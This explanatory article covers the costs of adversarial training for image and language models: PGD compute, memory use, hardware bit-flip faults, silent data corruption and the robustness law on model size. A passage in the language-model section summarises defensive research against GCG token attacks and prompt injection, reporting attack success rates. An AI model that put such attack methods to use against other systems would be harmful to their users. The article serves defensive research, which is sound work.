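# The costs of adversarial training: computation, model size and sensitivity to hardware faults

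## What are adversarial training and hardware faults, and how could one affect the other?

Adversarial training trains a neural network to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its input to mislead it. A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions. It multiplies by numbers called weights, which are set during training, and each layer passes intermediate results, called activations, to the next. Hardware faults are errors in the chips that store and multiply these numbers. Vehicles and robots need networks that withstand both altered inputs and hardware faults, but researchers have mostly studied the two problems separately. In a handful of experiments since 2019 that examined them together, adversarially trained networks were often more sensitive to hardware faults than ordinary ones. Adversarial training also takes more computation, and engineers often use it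 with a larger network.

### Training against altered inputs

An adversarial example is an input that has been changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a model gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simple explanation of why such inputs exist in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A unit in a network adds up many inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If an attacker shifts each of n inputs by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. An image has thousands of pixels, so a small shift in each can change the sum a lot.

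Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, applies this idea to a whole network. It computes how the loss (a number that measures how wrong the output is) changes with each pixel, then shifts every pixel's value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of images altered by the attack. This fell to 17.9% after training on a mixture of altered and unaltered images.

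Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of adversarial training as a min-max objective:

min over θ of E [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the weights, L the loss and δ the alteration. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attack may make to any pixel. The inner part searches for the worst alteration within the budget, E averages the resulting loss over the images, and the outer part searches for the weights that minimize this average. With ε = 0, the formula is ordinary training.

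Finding the exact worst case is out of reach for a deep network, so in practice an attack stands in for the inner maximum. The usual one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats this step:

next x = Π( x + α × sign of the gradient of L with respect to x )

For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size α = 2 and a budget of ε = 8, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. A pixel with the value 100 might start the attack at 105, a random point inside the budget. The network processes the altered image, and a backward pass computes the gradient of the loss for every pixel. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. If the sign is positive for this pixel, its value rises by 2, to 107. Another positive step would take it to 109, outside the permitted range of 92 to 108, so the projection Π sets it back to 108. *Understanding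 Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (Dangarikar and Merkel, 2026) explicitly describes a second clipping operation, which keeps every pixel within the values that an image can hold. A pixel at 250 can therefore rise only to 255, although the budget would allow 258.

After the last PGD step, training computes the loss on the altered image and adjusts the weights to lower it. The next time the image comes up, the attack starts over against the new weights. Each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass, which is the main source of the extra computation in training.

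Danskin's theorem justifies adjusting the weights in this way when the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true worst case, but neither condition holds for these networks. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiment instead. They found that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training, and that when they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, the runs ended at very similar losses. Training objectives also differ between studies. Dangarikar and Merkel minimize the mean of the loss on clean images and the loss on altered ones, whereas the objective above includes only the loss on altered images.

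Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered inputs. Robust accuracy is accuracy on inputs altered by a particular attack, which has to be reported with the figure. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points.

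### Faults in the hardware

Many networks run on accelerators, which are chips with a grid of small units. Each unit multiplies a weight by an activation and adds the product to a running total called the partial sum. Faults can corrupt weights, activations and partial sums.

A transient bit flip in memory changes a stored 0 to 1 or a 1 to 0 without damaging the chip. High-energy particles can cause these flips, and *AFarePart* (2025), a study of how to divide networks among accelerators, adds causes such as voltage dips, electromagnetic interference and transmission noise. It also distinguishes flips in stored weights from flips in activations. The wrong value stays until the chip overwrites it, and the chip may read it many times before then, because accelerators save energy by keeping data in nearby buffers and reusing it. Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) point out in *Understanding Error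 Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* that one fault in such a buffer can therefore spread to several places in a short time, whereas the chip reads a fault in the latches of its arithmetic units only once.

Those one-off faults are transient errors in logic, which can affect input pixels, partial sums or output activations. They produce a wider range of error patterns than memory faults do. Fasfous, Frickenstein and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mind the Scaling Factors* that a corrupted weight in memory spoils every computation that uses it, while an error in logic may spoil only some of them.

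The effect of a bit flip depends heavily on where it occurs. Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, simulated an accelerator that holds weights and activations in 8-bit registers and partial sums in 32-bit ones. They ran each image once without a fault, then repeatedly with a single flip in a random register bit at a random moment. In a small fully connected network, flips in the 8-bit registers hardly ever changed the answer, while flips in the 32-bit accumulators, which collect the partial sums, changed it in up to about a quarter of cases. This is plausible because the product of two 8-bit numbers is at most 16,384 in size, while a flip of bit 20 in a partial sum shifts it by more than a million. Accumulators also hold their contents for longer, so there is more time for a fault to occur.

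A stuck-at fault permanently holds a bit, weight or unit at one value, whatever the chip tries to write there. Dangarikar and Merkel list manufacturing defects, ageing, environmental stress and deliberate attack as causes. Such faults are common in memristors, devices that store a weight as an electrical resistance, but they also occur in ordinary processors. Guerrero-Balaguera, Galasso and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment of Neural Networks in GPUs*, built a tool to inject permanent faults into the registers and arithmetic units of graphics processors, because earlier work had looked only at effects on the network's parameters. *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a circuit-level study of a six-layer network that found permanent faults more harmful than passing ones, as one might expect, since a permanent fault recurs with every input.

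Liu, Gao and colleagues (2022) write in their survey *Fault-Tolerant Deep Learning* that defences against noisy inputs may help somewhat with hardware faults, but they expect the benefit to be limited. An adversarial example alters the input and leaves the weights and the arithmetic intact. In the min-max objective, the search for the worst case varies δ but keeps θ exactly as stored, so the objective does not penalise a high loss when the weights themselves are slightly wrong.

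### Eight-bit numbers and the size of an error

During training, weights and activations are usually floating-point numbers, with fine gradations over a wide range. To save memory and energy, engineers often convert them to 8-bit integers before deployment. Fasfous and colleagues write this quantization as:

x_q = clip(round(x_f / v), c)

The real value x_f becomes the integer x_q. The scaling factor v is the real value that one integer step represents. Rounding gives a whole number, and clipping caps values at the limit c so that the result fits among the 256 integers from −128 to 127. Engineers choose v and c for each layer through calibration, which means running sample data through the trained network and observing the range of values. A layer with widely spread values needs a large v, because the same 256 integers must cover a wider range.

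Counting bits from 0, a flip of bit n moves the integer by 2 to the power n. The flip of bit 2 is thus a change of 4 steps and the flip of bit 6 a change of 64. What this means in real values depends on v:

| Flipped bit | Integer change | Real change at v = 0.01 | Real change at v = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit 2 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Bit 6 | 64 | 0.64 | 4.48 |

At v = 0.01, the chip stores an activation of 0.5 as 50, and flipping bit 6 changes this to 114, which stands for 1.14. At v = 0.07, the chip stores the same activation as 7, which stands for 0.49, and the same flip changes this to 71, which stands for 4.97. The ratio of seven between the two values of v is realistic, as Fasfous and colleagues measured differences of up to about that size between adversarially trained and ordinary versions of the same layer.

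Clipping also limits the damage, because however large an error grows inside a layer, the quantization before the next layer cuts it off at that layer's limit. In real values, the limit is roughly 127 × v, where v is the scaling factor, so it is 1.27 at v = 0.01 and 8.89 at v = 0.07. A larger scaling factor therefore raises this limit as well as the size of each flip. However, a flip of bit 6 is always the same share of the layer's full range, so if every value in a layer were seven times larger, the error would be no larger relative to those values. The harm is greatest where a few extreme values stretch the range and most values stay small.

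### What counts as a failure

Fasfous and colleagues count a failure whenever a fault changes the network's prediction, regardless of the correct label. Li, Hari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, use the same test and call it SDC-1, where SDC stands for silent data corruption, an error that no alarm reports. Dangarikar and Merkel instead measure how far accuracy falls. Duddu, Pillai and colleagues (2019) also measure the fall in accuracy in *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings*, although they formally define fault tolerance as the faulty network's output staying close to the fault-free output.

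Accuracy loss and disagreement can rank networks' robustness to faults in opposite orders. A fault can make correct answers wrong, make wrong answers correct, or replace wrong answers with different wrong ones. The loss of accuracy is the first group minus the second, while disagreement is the sum of all three. For example, if a fault turns 10% of all answers from right to wrong in a network with 92% clean accuracy and changes nothing else, accuracy falls by 10 points and disagreement is 10%. In a second network, with 80% clean accuracy, the fault might make 9% of answers wrong, correct 4%, and replace one wrong answer with another in 7%. The second network then loses only 5 points of accuracy, half as much as the first, but its disagreement is 20%, twice as high.

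Model compression also alters a finished network, and it can change individual answers without changing overall accuracy. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that compressed language models often matched the original's accuracy even though many answers had flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 1,707 test results for compressed models and found 145 with exactly the same accuracy as the original. In 128 of those, some answers had changed between right and wrong. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 17.17% of answers went from right to wrong and another 17.17% from wrong to right, so about a third changed, although an exact tie in accuracy can easily occur by chance with so few questions.

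The choice of measure matters for adversarially trained networks because their clean accuracy is usually lower. They have less accuracy to lose, and more wrong answers that a fault can correct or change to other wrong answers. If faults reduce two ten-class networks to guessing, at about 10% accuracy, the one that began at 95% loses 85 points and the one that began at 80% loses 70, though both are now equally useless. Disagreement avoids this problem and is the fairer measure of how far a fault disturbs a network, but it also counts changes from one wrong answer to another, which a user may not care about. Reporting only one of the two measures leaves room for doubt about how the networks rank.

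### Exposure and sensitivity

Adversarial training could raise the number of failures by increasing a model's exposure to hardware faults, its sensitivity to them, or both. Exposure is the expected number of faults, given how many bits the model occupies, how many operations it performs and how long it runs. Sensitivity is the probability that a given fault changes the model's output. The expected number of failures is exposure multiplied by sensitivity.

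Suppose that particles flip 100 of a network's bits per billion hours of operation, and that one flip in a hundred changes a prediction. The network then has one failure per billion hours, or 1 FIT (failures in time). The rate would double to 2 FIT if the network had twice as many bits with the same sensitivity, or if it stayed the same size but two flips in a hundred changed a prediction. Engineers could not distinguish these two cases by counting failures in the field, yet the first calls for a smaller network or better-protected memory and the second for a change in training.

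Reliability engineers already make a similar distinction. In *Thales*, Tyagi, Gan and Liu (2022) distinguish how often a device fails from how accurate a network is after a transient error, and they study the latter. They also found that existing tools underestimated the loss of accuracy because they treated every weight and activation as equally likely to be hit. Sensitivity is therefore an average over the faults that a particular chip produces, and it may differ on another chip. It also varies with the network. Jonckers and colleagues simulated two networks on the same accelerator and the same digits. Faults in the worst register changed the answer in about 25% of cases for the fully connected network and about 2.5% for LeNet, a small convolutional network.

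Adversarial training adds no parameters to a fixed architecture. It finds different values for the same parameters θ, and PGD alters images during training but isn't part of the finished network. Fasfous and colleagues describe their adversarially trained and ordinary networks as structurally identical, and Dangarikar and Merkel likewise trained one small network both ways. In such comparisons, both versions have equal exposure, so any difference in failures under the same faults must come from sensitivity.

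Any growth in model size is a separate design choice. Goodfellow and colleagues enlarged their MNIST network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer when they trained it on adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues made the layers of their CIFAR-10 network ten times wider because they found that small networks could not fit strong attacks. The number of weights between two layers is roughly proportional to the product of their widths, so widening both tenfold gives about a hundred times as many weights that a fault could corrupt.

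## How much computation and memory does adversarial training add during training?

Adversarial training with PGD multiplies the computation of training by roughly the number of attack steps plus one, but it barely changes the memory that training needs. In ordinary training, each batch of images takes one forward and one backward pass. A k-step attack adds k such pairs before the weight update. One epoch, meaning one trip through the training data, therefore costs:

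adversarial epoch ≈ (k + 1) × standard epoch

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, or 391 batches of 128, so ordinary training runs 391 forward-backward passes per epoch. With k = 10, the attack adds 3,910 passes, which brings the total to 4,301, eleven times as many. If a standard epoch takes 13 seconds, an adversarial one takes about 2 minutes 23 seconds.

Measured times roughly match the rule. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, measured 104.9 seconds per epoch with a seven-step attack and 13.1 seconds with a method that makes one pass per batch, a ratio of 8.0. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, measured a ratio of 6.9 for seven steps (5,418 minutes against 780). The rule is approximate partly because an attack needs gradients for the pixels but not for the weights, so software that skips the weight gradients runs attack passes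 faster than update passes. Shafahi and colleagues also describe two earlier projects on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. One used ten attack steps and 11 times the ordinary computation. The other used thirty steps and 31 times the ordinary computation, and ran on 128 graphics processors (GPUs).

### Cheaper attacks and their failures

"Free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2019, avoids the extra passes by computing two gradients in each backward pass, one to update the weights and one to alter the images. It trains on each batch m times in a row, then uses the last alteration as the starting point for the next batch. It divides the number of epochs by m to keep the total number of passes the same. On CIFAR-10 with m = 8, training took 785 minutes, almost the same as ordinary training. Robust accuracy against a 20-step attack was 46.8%,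 compared with 45.8% for a network trained with seven-step PGD.

The results on ImageNet were less favourable. At a budget of 4, free training took 3,016 minutes and two-step PGD took 10,435, but the PGD network was more accurate both on clean images (64.1% against 60.2%) and under a 50-step attack (36.4% against 31.9%). Increasing the number of repeats from m = 2 to m = 8 also reduced clean accuracy, from 71.2% to 58.1% at a budget of 2.

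Wong and colleagues returned to the fast gradient sign method, which needs two passes per batch. They moved each image to a random point within the budget, took a single step of 1.25 × ε and clipped the result. This reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 6 minutes. On ImageNet it reached 43% at a budget of 2 in 12 hours, where free training had taken 52. Most of the speed-up on CIFAR-10 came from a different network, a short training schedule and lower-precision arithmetic. On their hardware, these changes cut the time for seven-step PGD from 4,966 minutes with the original code to 17.5 minutes. Replacing PGD with the single step made training only a further 2.8 times faster and lost some robustness. In longer runs with the same speed-ups, the single-step network reached 46.1% accuracy against PGD, while the PGD-trained network reached 50.7%.

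Single-step training can also fail completely. When Wong and colleagues raised the step size to 16, the network kept a clean accuracy of 86%, but its robust accuracy against PGD was 0.00%. They called this catastrophic overfitting. The network becomes robust to the single-step attack used in training but loses its robustness to stronger attacks, so the failure doesn't show up in the training loss.

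A random start only partly solves the problem. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) showed that the collapse still happens when larger alterations are allowed. It attributed the benefit of the random start to making the alterations smaller on average, since a single gradient is more accurate for small alterations. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that on CIFAR-10 the random start delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. Wong and colleagues' 6-minute run lasted 15 epochs, fewer than either figure.

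Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found that a collapsed network resists single-step attacks of some sizes and fails against others, including smaller ones. They attribute this to the fixed step size, since the network can learn to classify images correctly at that distance from the original without doing so closer in. Their method varies the step size and monitors whether the gradients before and after the attack step still point the same way. Training computes both gradients anyway, so the check adds almost no overhead. In one run, the agreement between the gradients began to fall about 50 batches before robust accuracy visibly did.

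Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every 100 batches during a collapse. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights kept its accuracy against PGD at 44–46% throughout. Pan therefore resets the weights to this average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset and none did with it. The reset must be combined with a more elaborate training loss that takes three forward passes per batch, because in plain single-step training the average eventually drifts too.

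Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty methods using the same networks, training schedule and data. The table gives some of their results. Robust accuracy is measured against AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks, and memory is peak GPU use. Tiny-ImageNet is a harder dataset with larger images.

| Training method | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Time, CIFAR-10 | Memory, CIFAR-10 | Memory, Tiny-ImageNet |
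|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step, random start | 43.1% | 1,902 s | 1.39 GB | 4.56 GB |
| Free | 44.3% | 1,979 s | 1.40 GB | 4.57 GB |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.9% | 2,647 s | 2.54 GB | 18.57 GB |
| LIET | 50.0% | 2,605 s | 1.40 GB | 4.61 GB |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 2,937 s | 1.90 GB | 6.58 GB |
| PGD | 44.3% | 6,954 s | 1.30 GB | 4.47 GB |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 7,027 s | 1.39 GB | 4.56 GB |

On CIFAR-10, the best single-step methods now score within about half a point of PGD with averaged weights and take around 40% of the time. The two schemes from 2019 and 2020 score six to seven points below PGD with averaged weights, but researchers still use them. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), for example, trained its robust models with the free method. The benchmark also somewhat favors unstable methods, because it keeps the checkpoint from each run that does best on held-out images, so a late collapse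 does not affect the final score. NuAT did well on CIFAR-10 but reached only 10.2% on Tiny-ImageNet, half the score of PGD with averaged weights.

### What fills the memory

During training, a GPU holds the weights, a gradient for each weight, the optimizer's running statistics and the activations that the forward pass saves for the backward pass. ResNet-18, which Pan and Yao used for CIFAR-10, has about 11 million weights. At four bytes each, these take about 45 MB. The gradients and the optimizer's momentum each take the same amount, for a total of about 135 MB. Most of the remaining gigabyte or so is probably activations, whose memory use grows with batch size and image size.

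PGD steps run one after another, and the activations from each step can be discarded before the next begins. Only the altered images have to be kept between steps, and a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images takes 1.6 MB. Single-step training and PGD with averaged weights therefore had the same peak memory use, 1.39 GB, even though PGD took 3.7 times as long.

Some variants do need more memory:

- Averaging the weights requires another copy of them. In the benchmark this added about 0.09 GB to PGD on both datasets, as one would expect of a cost that depends on the network and not on the images.
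- TRADES, a widely used alternative to the standard loss, penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and altered images. The update has to process both batches and keep activations for both, so a k-step attack costs about k + 2 passes. Pan and Yao did not measure TRADES, but NuAT also compares clean and altered outputs, and it needed 37% more memory than plain single-step training on CIFAR-10 and 44% more on Tiny-ImageNet.
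- FGSM-PGI starts its attack from alterations found earlier in training. Saving one alteration per image, at four bytes per value, would take 0.6 GB for CIFAR-10 and 4.9 GB for Tiny-ImageNet, so this cost grows with the dataset.
- Adversarial weight perturbation, which also trains against small harmful changes to the weights, needs room for a temporary copy of them.

All of this memory is free again once training ends.

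### Large vision and language models

Reported adversarial training times for larger vision models range from hours to weeks of GPU time. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) adversarially trained two versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on ImageNet. The smaller version took about 10 hours on one A100 GPU, and the larger took about 6 days on four, or about 576 GPU-hours. Researchers often use fewer attack steps at this scale to reduce computation. *Generalist++* (2025) used three PGD steps on ImageNet instead of ten, which reduced the passes per batch from eleven to four.

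Adversarial training adds less overhead when most of the model stays frozen. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) estimated that one adversarial step adds about 66% to the computation of fine-tuning a model that handles images and text. Measured training time increased by much less, about 2.5 hours for a model with 13 billion parameters on eight A100s.

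Text is harder to attack than images because it consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), which an attacker cannot shift by a small amount. The standard search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, tests many of them with forward passes, keeps the best single replacement and repeats the process. Continuous adversarial training avoids this search by running PGD on the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. Latent adversarial training runs PGD on hidden states, the activations in a middle layer.

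*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares these approaches on language models that classify text. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters, on film reviews. Computation is in trillions of floating-point operations per training step, and the last column is the share of correctly classified reviews that a GCG attack made the model misclassify.

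| Training method | Computation per step | GCG success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 97% |
| Token search (R2D2) | 3,750 | 58% |
| Attacks on embeddings | 185 | 8% |
| Attacks on hidden states | 167 | 2% |
| He and colleagues' method | 140 | 15% |

For this model, token search took 22 times as much computation as attacks on hidden states, and for two smaller models it took about five times as much. The search accounted for over 97% of the computation, even though R2D2 reuses adversarial examples from earlier rounds. Training with attacks on hidden states still took much more computation than ordinary fine-tuning, because the eight PGD steps made up about two-thirds of its total.

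He and colleagues reduced both parts of the remaining overhead. They ran the attack on a copy of the model with a quarter of its feed-forward neurons removed, and they froze the model's weights and trained only a small correction to its hidden states. Across the three models, this cut computation by an average of 29.6% and peak memory by 57–74% compared with full training against hidden-state attacks. The memory saving is so large because frozen weights need neither gradients nor optimizer statistics. At two bytes per value, 7.5 billion weights take 15 GB, while their gradients and the two running averages kept by an optimizer such as AdamW would take another 45 GB.

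Training on attacks that need less computation does not always protect a model against attacks that use real text. On a password-checking task with very short inputs, GCG still succeeded 88% of the time after training on hidden-state attacks, but only 4% of the time after training with token search. *SecPO* (2026) tested training on six versions of embedding attacks as a defence against prompt injection, in which text that a model reads contains hostile instructions. Injections succeeded in 2.2% to 7.0% of cases, compared with 1.8% after training on a fixed set of attack texts, which does not require generating attacks during training. A compromise is to add a few token attacks to the embedding attacks. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such method, MixAT, as performing better than embedding attacks alone at a similar running time.

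Total computation can be modest for small language models. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) combined four kinds of adversarial training, including PGD and token swaps. Training took about 20 hours on one H100 GPU for a small search model, and 9 hours on four H100s for a three-billion-parameter reward model, which scores another model's answers.

### Hardware faults during training

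Longer training also gives the hardware more time to make mistakes. If faults occur at a constant rate per accelerator-hour, the expected number during training is:

expected faults = fault rate × number of accelerators × hours

Ten-step PGD needs about eleven times the accelerator-hours of standard training, so it should encounter about eleven times as many hardware faults. For language models, this multiplier usually applies only to fine-tuning, because pretraining, which takes much longer, has already been done without attacks.

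The most concerning faults here cause silent data corruption. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) cites reports that such errors caused 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions while Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,000 H100s, and occurred every week or two while Google trained Gemini. Both figures exclude undetected corruption. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites an analysis of Meta's data centres that found about 1 in 1,000 machines affected.

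At these rates, the smaller projects above face very little risk. If a run on 16,000 GPUs has one event a week, or one per 2.7 million GPU-hours, there would be about a 1 in 5,000 chance of an event during the 576 GPU-hours for the larger CLIP model. But a run that would average one event without adversarial training would average eleven with ten-step PGD.

Assuming a constant error rate is a simplification, because errors cluster on faulty machines. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) traces most of them to hidden defects that appear only under certain conditions or after enough stress. Extra hours on a sound machine therefore add little risk, while a defective one may corrupt a run repeatedly. Spreading the extra work over more machines raises the chance of including a defective one. If 1 in 1,000 machines is defective, that chance is about 1% for a job on 10 machines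 and about 10% for a job on 110.

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) injected faults into matrix multiplications while training language models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Some faults produced invalid numbers that spread through the calculation, some caused brief jumps in the loss, and others left the weights permanently different from those of a fault-free run. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* likewise found that weights could drift towards a different solution while the loss stayed similar, so a run with a normal loss curve may still have had errors.

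Altenbernd and Wiesner limited the damage by watching for suspicious weight updates and recomputing the latest training step when they found one. With ten-step PGD, recomputing a full step would take eleven passes instead of one. However, faults during the attack should usually do less harm than faults during the update. PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient and keeps the image within its budget, so a wrong gradient mostly weakens the attack for that batch. An invalid number, though, can pass through both operations and reach the weights. Both fault studies used ordinary language-model training, so nobody has yet tested whether ten-step PGD leads to eleven times as much damage or considerably less.

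## Does a robust model have to be larger?

Adversarial training adds no parameters, but engineers often choose large networks for it. Small networks can become fairly robust, although the highest robust accuracies come from large ones. Size also seems to matter more for robust accuracy than for clean accuracy. How much larger a network should be depends on the robust accuracy its designers want, the training data they have and the architecture they choose.

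### Small networks under strong attacks

The best-known evidence that a robust model has to be larger comes from the handwritten-digit experiments of Mądry and colleagues. They started with a tiny convolutional network, with 2 filters in its first layer, 4 in its second and 64 units in a fully connected layer, and kept doubling all three numbers. Each doubling gives about four times as many weights. Small networks could learn to read the digits with ordinary training, but gave the same answer for every image when trained against PGD with a budget of 0.3, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

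This collapse makes sense under the min-max objective. A network that assigns each of the ten digits a probability of 10% has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, on every image, and altering the image cannot raise that loss. If a network is too small to keep the loss on altered images below 2.3, it does best by ignoring the image.

Mądry and colleagues use a picture of points on a plane to explain why a robust model needs more capacity. A straight line may separate two classes of points, but a robust classifier has to separate the small squares around the points, each containing all the permitted alterations of its point. The line may cut through some of those squares, so the network needs a more complicated boundary.

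In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) estimated the network sizes from the published graph. Robust accuracy jumped from roughly 10%, the level of random guessing, to roughly 90% at around 200,000 parameters. It reached about 95% at around 3 million, fifteen times as many parameters.

### The universal law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke also proved a theorem that could explain why robust networks need so many parameters. It concerns a model's Lipschitz constant, Lip(f), the largest change in output per unit change in input. If Lip(f) is small, a small change to the input cannot change the output much.

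Suppose that there are n training examples, that each input consists of d numbers, and that the model has p parameters. Any model that fits the training labels more closely than their noise level must have a large Lipschitz constant unless p is around n × d. In symbols, the following holds with high probability for every model f in the class at once:

if (1/n) × Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² ≤ σ² − γ, then Lip(f) ≥ c × (γ/σ) × √(nd/p)

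The noise level σ² is the average variance of the label given the input, γ is how far the training error lies below σ², and c covers a constant and some logarithmic factors. When p = n, the bound is proportional to √d, which is 28 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Quadrupling the number of parameters halves the bound, and at p = nd it no longer grows with n or d.

The theorem rests on three assumptions:

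- Small changes in the parameters change the function only slightly, and no parameter is larger than some polynomial in n and d.
- The labels contain some noise, so σ² is above zero.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or are a mixture of groups that do. Isoperimetry means that a function with Lipschitz constant L stays close to its average on almost all inputs. The probability that it deviates by t or more is at most 2 × exp(−dt²/(2kL²)), where k is a constant. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property.

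The proof is easiest to follow with random labels of +1 and −1 and a perfect fit. By isoperimetry, a function with Lipschitz constant L stays near its average on most inputs, so it cannot equal +1 on a large share of inputs and −1 on another large share. The probability that it matches all n labels is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²). For a set of N such functions, the probability that at least one matches is at most N times as large, so a match is likely only if log N is at least about nd/L². A model with p parameters behaves roughly like a set of functions with log N = p, which gives L ≥ √(nd/p).

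The proof counts functions, so it also applies to low-precision networks. A network stored in B bits can represent at most 2^B different functions, so B replaces p in the bound, and using fewer bits per parameter does not avoid the bound. Bubeck and Sellke showed that distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, can improve the trade-off only by a factor logarithmic in the size of the large network.

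### Why the theorem does not give a practical size

The theorem gives a minimum size for a network that fits noisy training labels smoothly, but engineers want correct answers on new images. Engineers can stop training before the network fits the noise, which Bubeck and Sellke acknowledge could avoid the bound. Early stopping is also useful in adversarial training because robust accuracy on new images can fall late in training.

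The Lipschitz constant is also a stricter measure than robust accuracy, because it depends on the steepest point anywhere in the input space, while robust accuracy depends only on the small region around each image. The theorem uses Euclidean distance, whereas the attacks above limit the change to each pixel. Bubeck and Sellke expect a similar law to hold for such attacks but did not prove one.

Having nd parameters does not guarantee a useful network. Bubeck and Sellke showed that their bound is nearly the best possible by building a function with n(d + 1) parameters, which has a smooth bump at each training point, as high as that point's label. This function fits the data smoothly, but it is little more than a stored copy of the training set, so there is no reason to expect it to classify new images correctly.

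Even as a rough guide, the formula depends on d, and nobody knows well what value to use. Images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so the appropriate d is probably an effective dimension far below the number of pixels. For MNIST, Bubeck and Sellke took values between 15 and 150, which gives 1 to 10 million parameters. The networks of Mądry and colleagues became robust somewhere between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke assumed a dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the pixel count and arrived at 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than any robust ImageNet network had at the time. However, they also cite an estimate that puts ImageNet's effective dimension at about 40, which would give only 560 million parameters with their figure of 14 million images. They call the exercise highly speculative.

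Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence losses*, extended the law from squared error to a broad family of losses, which according to *Does Order Matter* (2026) includes the common classification losses. The law may be weaker without its assumption of isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) concluded that for general data, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough, without the extra factor of d.

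### What wider layers improve

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, found that the benefit of width depends on how strongly training penalises the effect of alterations. They wrote the training loss as:

clean loss + λ × (extra loss caused by the worst alteration)

With λ = 1, this is the objective of Mądry and colleagues. Wu and colleagues trained 34-layer WideResNets, a widely used family of image classifiers, on CIFAR-10 at widths 1, 5 and 10. These networks have roughly 0.5, 12 and 46 million parameters. The table gives their robust accuracy against 20 steps of PGD.

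| Training | Width 1 | Width 5 | Width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard objective, λ = 1 | 48.0% | 50.9% | 50.1% |
| Standard objective, best λ for each width | 49.2% | 54.4% | 55.8% |
| TRADES, λ = 6 | 47.8% | 54.5% | 54.2% |
| TRADES, best λ for each width | 48.0% | 55.6% | 56.4% |

With λ fixed, going from width 5 to width 10 nearly quadrupled the number of parameters but brought no gain. With λ tuned for each width, the same change added about one point, while going from width 1 to width 5 added about five to eight points. For the standard objective, the widest network did best at λ = 2, the highest value tried, so a higher value might have improved it further.

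A network is robust on an image if it classifies the image correctly and keeps the same answer under every permitted alteration. Wu and colleagues measured the second property separately and called it perturbation stability. With TRADES at λ = 6, increasing the network's width factor from 1 to 10 raised clean accuracy from 76.3% to 84.9% but lowered stability from 69.3% to 67.3%. The wider network was still more robust overall because it classified more unaltered images correctly. A higher λ restored some of the lost stability but slightly lowered clean accuracy.

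This does not contradict the universal law, in which more parameters permit a smoother function. The law concerns the smoothest function that a network of a given size could represent, and training may not find that function. Wu and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the slope of the loss for networks whose weights stay close to their starting values. This limit grows with the square root of the width. An upper limit alone does not prove that the loss is steeper for wider networks, but the slopes Wu and colleagues measured during training did increase with width.

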